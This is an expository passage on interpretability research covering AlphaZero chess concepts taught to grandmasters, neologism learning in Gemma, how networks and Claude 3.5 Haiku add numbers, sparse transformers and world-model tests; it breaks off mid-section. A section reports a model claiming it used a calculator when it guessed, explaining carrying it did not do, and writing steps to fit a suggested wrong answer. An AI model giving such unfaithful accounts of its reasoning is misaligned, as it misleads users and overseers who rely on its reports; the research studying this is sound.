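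They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters, the highest-titled human players. They ran all of these through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. From each set they calculated basis vectors, a list of independent directions that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild the activations. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v from the first k basis vectors of each set:

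novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the squared distance between v and the closest vector that the basis can produce. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The researchers also used these activations to argue that AlphaZero has something new to offer. They calculated the rank of each set, which is the number of independent directions it contains, and used it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. Two other layers showed little or no difference. Before the network processed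 them, the positions had ranks of 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's, so more varied input doesn't seem to explain the result.

If AlphaZero's games span more directions than human games, then at least some of those directions don't occur in the sampled human games. That alone doesn't show that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, because a direction needn't be a concept. The rank also depends on which positions come up in play, and people may understand an idea without getting the chance to use it. A pattern can also appear in thousands of human games without anyone noticing it.

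The choice of network may also matter. AlphaZero's network learned only from AlphaZero's games, so it could be better at telling such positions apart. A network trained on human games might show the opposite difference. The comparison is a reasonable way to choose which layers to search, but it is weak evidence for superhuman knowledge. The novelty test has the same weaknesses.

### Teaching four grandmasters

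The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. In the preprint, the researchers thank the four by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written McGrath and colleagues' paper, so at least one of the four already knew AlphaZero's play well.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, apparently counting the repeats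 in the second phase.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

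In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of the opponent's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, White gives up 9 points of material for 6, and gets no immediate attack. White still stands better after this trade if the pawn has moved, but would be losing otherwise.

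In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was sheltering its king. The grandmaster called this advance "not natural" but described the move that prepared it as useful. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards. Other comments in the study included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

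The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words. They describe this one as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve the player's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, and they accept that it may not be obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also measured how the concept's vector relates to the vectors of human-labelled concepts. It was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but neither link explains why these positions belong together.

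The preprint also describes a failure with one concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces above material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind. Afterwards, he or she rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn. The players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

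### What the chess study leaves open

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the results for individual concepts (8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles) imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the average is less certain than reported. Each player also studied different concepts, so it is impossible to tell whether a large gain came from an easy concept or a quick learner.

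The study had no control group either. The researchers had compared their student networks with others that learned from random positions, but no grandmaster studied random examples of AlphaZero's play. The players may therefore have learned only to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players at this level look for moves that aren't obvious anyway. One set of puzzles may also have been harder than the other, which could have affected the scores, although the researchers assigned the puzzles at random.

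A larger study could give some players puzzles on one concept, give others an equal number of unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, and test both groups on that concept. Other teams would find it difficult to repeat the whole procedure because Google DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games. But the company has published all the puzzles used in the original study, so they could at least repeat the teaching.

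AlphaZero and people also have different aims. AlphaZero trained against itself, so it assumes its opponent plays as well as it does, and its training didn't reward winning quickly. A human player who is ahead will often simplify the game to avoid making a mistake when tired, and one who is behind may complicate it to make the opponent more likely to err. The preprint suggests that these different aims explain some of the differences between AlphaZero's moves and the grandmasters'. In such cases, the grandmaster may have understood AlphaZero's idea and had a sensible reason not to play it.

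Still, the procedure found plans that some of the world's best players mostly missed, and those players then solved more puzzles of the same type. Examples were enough to teach the concepts without naming them. This depended on having a game in which AlphaZero's moves could serve as the right answers, and players who already knew nearly everything else about it.

### New words for language models

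A set of examples is an inconvenient way to refer to a concept when discussing it or asking a language model to apply it. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts they want to understand and for human concepts they want to convey to machines.

One reason the position paper gives is that familiar words encourage people to see what they expect. For example, OpenAI researchers found a component in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The paper suggests writing "sentiment_M" instead, as a reminder that the model's concept of sentiment probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

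Hewitt and his co-authors answer several objections. One is that existing words are enough, since a long description can cover any new idea. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that a description is hard to reuse, whereas a short word like "house" can be used to form new ones such as "houseboat". Another objection is that machine concepts will come to match human ones as models improve. They think superhuman systems will instead widen the gap between the two, but the chess study gives this prediction only modest support. They also concede that having a word for something is not the same as understanding it.

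*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, and calculates with those numbers when the word appears in a prompt. The researchers added one new word and froze everything in the model except that word's embedding, so training could change only how the model interpreted the new word.

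To teach the model a new word meaning "in a single sentence", for example, the researchers took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the blank. A stronger model wrote three one-sentence answers to each question. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", an ordinary word unrelated to the concept. Gradient descent then adjusted it to make the one-sentence answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual long answers.

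The researchers did this for seven kinds of answer and tested each word on 100 new questions. They measured how far the word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

For the one-sentence word, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. Using the word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. The average gap closed across all seven kinds was 92%. The only poor result was for long answers, at 36%.

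### Asking the model what the word means

Because the rest of the model hadn't changed, Hewitt and his colleagues could ask it in plain English what the new word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. The training examples contained no definitions, but when asked about the word for deliberately wrong answers, the model described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

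A model's report about itself can be false, as when a model wrongly explains how it adds numbers. Hewitt and colleagues therefore check each report with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's own explanation of it and measure whether the explanation changes the answers in the same way the word did.

They tried two kinds of explanation. For the long one, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the new word and similar questions about its normal answers. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then turned both sets of replies into a single instruction. For the short one, they asked Gemma for synonyms and tested them one at a time. The table shows what share of the gap each explanation closed.

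| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves. But this test shows only that a description produces the behaviour, which it could do without accurately describing the word. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, so the answers were worse than both the training examples and the answers produced by the word itself. For "like", the researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, not on anything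 Gemma said about the word.

The synonyms did much worse, and the starting embeddings may be part of the reason. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. The model seems to have described the starting embedding, not what training added to it. The words for short answers and flattering answers show some of the same pattern. The first started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The second started from "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled".

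### Synonyms that only machines recognise

Some synonyms worked even though they looked wrong to the researchers. In an informal early experiment, they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, and one was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its lack answer on how to make tiramisu was little more than a list of three ingredients and the word "Repeat".

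The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4 even though it had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems to people unrelated to the concept but produces the same behaviour in models. This resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers, where two networks also respond alike to something that means little to people.

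The later tests of synonyms partly check whether any odd request would shorten the answers. "Record", which is just as odd, closed none of the gap for one-sentence answers, while "text" closed 60% and "statement" 86%. It is less clear that these synonyms are machine-only. The researchers judged that "lack" has little to do with brevity, but don't report asking other people. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing, and write less. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so the result doesn't show that models from other companies would respond the same way.

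### Whose concepts the new words stand for

The case for new words depends on machines having concepts that people don't, but most of the words trained so far stand for things that people chose and could already describe, such as brevity, flattery and refusal. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five subtler concepts from a standard collection, but people had picked these too. One of the five makes the model mention islands in its answers, so a question about getting promoted leads to remarks about being surrounded by water. The new words did about as well as the training examples on four of the five concepts.

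It makes sense to start with concepts whose meanings are known, because otherwise nobody can check whether a model has explained a word correctly. Schut and colleagues likewise tried their method on labelled concepts before looking for new ones. But a method that recovers known meanings may still fail on unknown ones. Human text contains many discussions of short answers and flattery, which may be why a model trained on it can describe them. The model may have no suitable words for a pattern that people have never discussed.

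The position paper trained a word, written "good_M", for a model's own notion of a good answer. The later paper trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer. People chose this criterion, but nobody specified what such answers should look like. When the researchers used the word to ask for such answers, 67% met the criterion, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead.

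This word partly conveys brevity, since 63% of the answers also counted as short. But it also conveys something else, which remains unexplained. When the researchers asked only for answers containing more numbers, 10% of the answers met Gemini's criterion. Adding the new word to the request raised that to 24%, although the share of short answers stayed at about 4%.

Plug-in evaluation would also be harder to use on a concept without a human name. For the seven simple words, the researchers could count sentences or ask another model to rate flattery from 1 to 10. No one can write such a scoring rule for a property they can't describe. The Gemini experiment used a second model's probabilities as the score instead, and the chess study used AlphaZero's moves. For a concept found inside a single language model, researchers would have to compare the answers the word produces directly with those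 its description produces, and check whether a person or a program could tell them apart.

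## How neural networks add numbers

A language model's explanation of how it adds is easier to check than its explanation of an invented word, because nobody may know what the invented word should mean. Everyone agrees on the right answers to addition problems, and most people learned at school to add the digits column by column, carrying 1 to the next column whenever a total reaches ten. If a model adds correctly and then describes this method, people will usually believe that it used the method. Researchers have looked inside several networks to find out how they actually add, starting with small ones that could do nothing else.

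### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the numbers start again after 12. In general, a + b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P, so 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have attention layers, which move information between the words or numbers in the input, and layers of neurons, which process that information. This one had a single attention layer and 512 neurons. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, while failing on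 the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

The researchers found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to P − 1 go round the circle. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

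cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

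To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the network would place neighbouring numbers 51.4° apart. That puts 5 at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The candidates get these scores:

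| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With seven numbers, the right answer scores much higher than any other. With 113, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such near-ties make the method imprecise if the network uses only one circle. Changing the frequency brings different wrong answers close to the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by one scores only 0.71, but one that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn.

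The network therefore uses five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Confirming the account by ablation

A network can have waves in its activations without using them, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured how its loss changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was making its outputs worse.

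The researchers also examined the neurons, one step earlier in the computation, and found that ten directions in the neurons' activations carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies. When they removed these directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability. They could also describe 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

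Knowing the method let the researchers follow its development during training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built up the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its results on new pairs stayed poor. Those results improved only after a training penalty on large parameters had removed the memorised answers. Anyone who tested only the network's answers would have seen no progress for thousands of passes.

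*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which has a quite different design. This might suggest that networks trained on modular addition always arrive at this solution.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that neural networks can learn different methods for the same addition task. They trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method described above, which the paper calls the clock. The other had an attention layer that passed on both numbers with equal weight, whatever the input. That network also arranged the numbers in circles, but it used the circles differently, in a method the paper calls the pizza.

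The clock adds two angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, somewhere inside the circle. The direction of this midpoint is half the sum of the two angles, give or take half a turn. Doubling it gives the direction of the answer and makes the half turn irrelevant. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4°, and twice that is 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network can do this using absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The score for candidate c is then

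|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The second is the clock's score. The first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 1, and the smaller value shrinks all the scores and brings the wrong answers' scores closer to the right one's. If two numbers are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. No two numbers are exactly opposite when P is 59, but some come close.

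This weakness let the researchers tell the methods apart. The right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the pizza network, but not in the clock network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza network's circles, the network got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle aren't on another. The clock network got every sum right after a similar reduction.

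Small changes in the strength of attention or the width of the network could change which of the two methods it learned. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and some used methods without circles. The details of the pizza method are also complicated. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had established the doubling step only by trying all possible inputs, and tries to explain how the neurons perform it.

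*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both methods, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Since 59 is prime, a network can't divide the numbers into equal groups like this, but it can do so approximately. In one pizza network, a group of neurons with frequency 15 favours answers about 3.9 (59/15) apart, which narrows the choice to roughly every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. The neurons of a clock network work in much the same way.

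Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The description they share explains why both networks need several frequencies. But to predict which sums a network is likely to get wrong, a tester also needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

### 36 + 59 in a commercial language model

A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. It uses attribution graphs, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The researchers first train a replacement for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The replacement resembles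 a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce what the neurons contribute to the model's computation. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, discard the weak influences, and label and group the remaining features by hand.

To label the features involved in addition, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to sums in a certain range, others to particular last digits. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

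- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" activate a feature for totals near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 activate a feature for totals ending in 5.

Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92. The second path works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but this method involves no carrying because the estimate already settles the tens digit.

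The model uses the same features in other contexts. In a list of scientific references, the feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, which is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit.

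The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before. The method the model described is a valid way to add 36 and 59, but apparently the model didn't use it.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by predicting texts in which people explain it, and those texts describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections led to right answers. The explanation therefore need not match the method. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model's descriptions of invented words often produced the behaviour those words referred to, so models' reports about themselves aren't always wrong, though how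 fluent a report is doesn't show whether it is accurate.

### Rules of thumb or a helix

Two other research groups studied how openly available language models add, and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models have no general method, only a "bag of heuristics". They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of its arithmetic. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the probability of all answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to even numbers, or to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided. Each makes the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, and their combined effect is enough for the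 model to produce it.

The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The drop was partial because each sum depends on several rules. Many rules also applied to the sums the model got wrong, but together they did not favor the right answer strongly enough.

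Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They could describe the activations for a number a by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The T = 10 circle records the last digit, the T = 2 circle records whether the number is odd or even, and the first term grows steadily with the number. The first term and a single circle would together form a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, much as a clock network adds angles, and then read the answer from it.

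Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether models use the helix by giving a model one sum, such as 12 + 30, and replacing its activations for 12 with the helix for another number, such as 47. If the model uses the helix, the answer should shift towards 77. In GPT-J, the helix had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations for the replacement number, while a polynomial curve with the same number of terms had 37%. But they couldn't find the step that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The helix also worked less well on some other tasks, such as integer division, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

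The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it also responds to one part of the circle with T = 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. One group described how the model stores numbers, and the other described what single neurons do with them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths would fit either description.

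The groups still disagree about whether the neurons' work amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard repeating patterns as only part of a more complicated mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that the method they describe may be one of several that a model uses together, and that the evidence for it is weaker in Llama. GPT-J got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, which is poor for a system with a general method of adding, though noise in the helices could explain some of the errors. Both groups chose rules or curves that people can recognise, so they may have missed other patterns.

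Models also use different methods for different tasks. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about hours, days or months by adding in base 10 and then converting the total. To find the time five hours after 22:00, it would get 27 and turn that into 3. This is closer to what many people do than the small transformers' method, which would use a circle with 24, 7 or 12 positions.

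### An explanation is evidence to be checked

Suppose a company uses a model that adds like Claude 3.5 Haiku, and some of its totals are wrong by ten. A developer who believes the model's explanation will suspect the carrying and test sums like 36 + 59, where the last digits add up to more than nine. If the fault is in the rough estimate, the model may also get 32 + 54 wrong, where there is nothing to carry. It may also answer 105 to 36 + 59, when forgetting to carry would give 85. The developer can check for this by comparing errors on sums with and without a carry, before examining the model's internals.

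The explanation about carrying the 1 still has some value, because it suggests something to test and may be fairly accurate for some models even if it is false for others. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists studies that found components for passing on carries in language models with about 7 billion parameters. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work on sums of about ten digits, in which a model's answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

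Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model reads its earlier words as it continues. But it may have no effect, and it may leave out things that do. Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents the model's internal process. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of their experiments, reports that the written reasoning matched the internal process in one case and differed from it in others. Given a hard calculation and no hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. Given the same problem with a suggested answer and a request to check it, the model wrote steps that supported the wrong answer. Anthropic's post, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the model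 settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it.

These few examples from a 2024 model show that written reasoning can mislead while looking like an ordinary worked solution, but they don't show how often this happens. A reviewer can test for this without interpretability tools by changing the hint and checking whether the steps change to fit the new hint.

### What attribution graphs leave out

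The graphs used to check the model's explanations are incomplete too. They describe the replacement, whose activations don't quite match the original model's. For each prompt, the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The replacement also covers only the neurons. The graph takes the attention pattern from the original model and treats it as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In one example, about finding the opposite of a word, the method missed an important influence because it passed through attention.

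Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their simplified diagrams also depend on how they chose to group the features.

The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model, as in the *Polymer* example. Such a test can confirm that a feature matters, but it can't rule out another mechanism that the graph missed. For example, the model might carry some digits in a part of the computation that the error nodes cover. The two paths are much better supported than the model's explanation, but nobody has shown that the model uses only those paths. Quanta Magazine also reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations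 of the same task, for no apparent reason, so an account of one prompt may not hold for a similar one.

### Training networks with few connections

Developers can also restrict training to encourage order in a network, much as Thompson could have restricted his search. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the strongest connections to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one connection in a thousand remained. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread a concept over many places or use one neuron for many unrelated jobs.

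They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it with all the others held at their average activations. At the same overall performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

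One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Later, an attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

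Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It needs two if it lies inside another list. A person would count the brackets that are still open. The model instead averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. An account of a model's method is most useful when it predicts errors before anyone has seen them, and Gao and colleagues used this one to predict two mistakes that no careful programmer would make. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and lead the model to close a simple list twice. A very long inner list should lower the average, so that the model closes it only once. Both predictions were correct, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

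Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both for training and for use. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the model worse. Using a larger model improves both, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of remaining connections. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable models.

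The researchers spent about a day on each of the three small circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen them because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial share of the remaining connections in sparse models each have a meaning that researchers can state and test, which is not true of dense models.

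Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. Changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Since a sparse copy of an entire leading model would cost too much, Gao and colleagues suggest building one only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request.

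## Correct predictions without a coherent map

The small OpenAI model that averages its open brackets usually closes a list correctly, though it never counts them. People don't expect this, because a person who keeps giving right answers normally understands the subject. If a taxi driver crosses town without ever trying to turn into a street that doesn't exist, we assume she knows the streets and will find another route when one is closed. Researchers call the equivalent knowledge in an AI system a world model, meaning an internal representation of how a domain is laid out or how it changes, from which correct predictions follow.

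### Why a legal next step proves little

A common test for a world model is to give the system the start of a sequence, such as the first moves of a game, and check whether its next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that passes this test without any information about the game. In the game, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, and they can use any column that isn't full. The program picks a column at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

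Vafa and colleagues also proved that a system whose next steps are exactly right in every situation has recovered the rules completely. But a system that is right 99% of the time can still be far from recovering them, because two situations may allow the same next step, and many of the same steps after that, before they differ. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata (idealised machines that move between states by fixed rules), guarantees only that some sequence of steps, perhaps a long one, is allowed from one of two distinct states but not the other. A useful test therefore has to check more than one step ahead.

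### Two tests in a town with four streets

Imagine a town with corners A, B, C and D, and four one-way streets:

- A to B, heading north
- B to C, heading east
- A to C, heading northeast
- C to D, heading east

Every ride starts at A. The routes "north, east" and "northeast" both lead to C, where the only possible continuation is a single "east". A model with a correct map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. This is called the compression test because the model has to reduce different histories to the same state.

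The distinction test uses routes to different corners. "North" leads to B and "northeast" leads to C. East is the only legal next turn at both corners, so checking the next turn can't show whether the model distinguishes them. A taxi can go east twice from B but only once from C, so the model should allow "east, east" after "north" and not after "northeast".

Suppose a model treats "northeast" as if it led to B. Its next turn is still legal, and the error doesn't appear until the turn after that, at D. But the model fails the compression test because it allows "east, east" after "northeast" but not after "north, east". It also fails the distinction test because it allows the same continuations after "north" and "northeast".

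A real city has too many continuations to check them all. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations of one route and checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. A single rejected turn counted as a failure. The distinction test has two scores, based on the shortest continuations that are possible after one route but not the other:

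recall = (true differences that the model reproduces) / (all true differences)

precision = (the model's differences that are true) / (all the model's differences)

The faulty model in the example has a recall of 0, since it misses the only true difference between B and C.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, written as compass directions. The first set of routes contained the shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second added imaginary traffic delays, which changed the best path, and the third consisted of random walks. The model trained on the first set had 89 million parameters, and the other two models had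 1.5 billion each.

The models were good at finding their way. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the activations. The new tests gave a different result:

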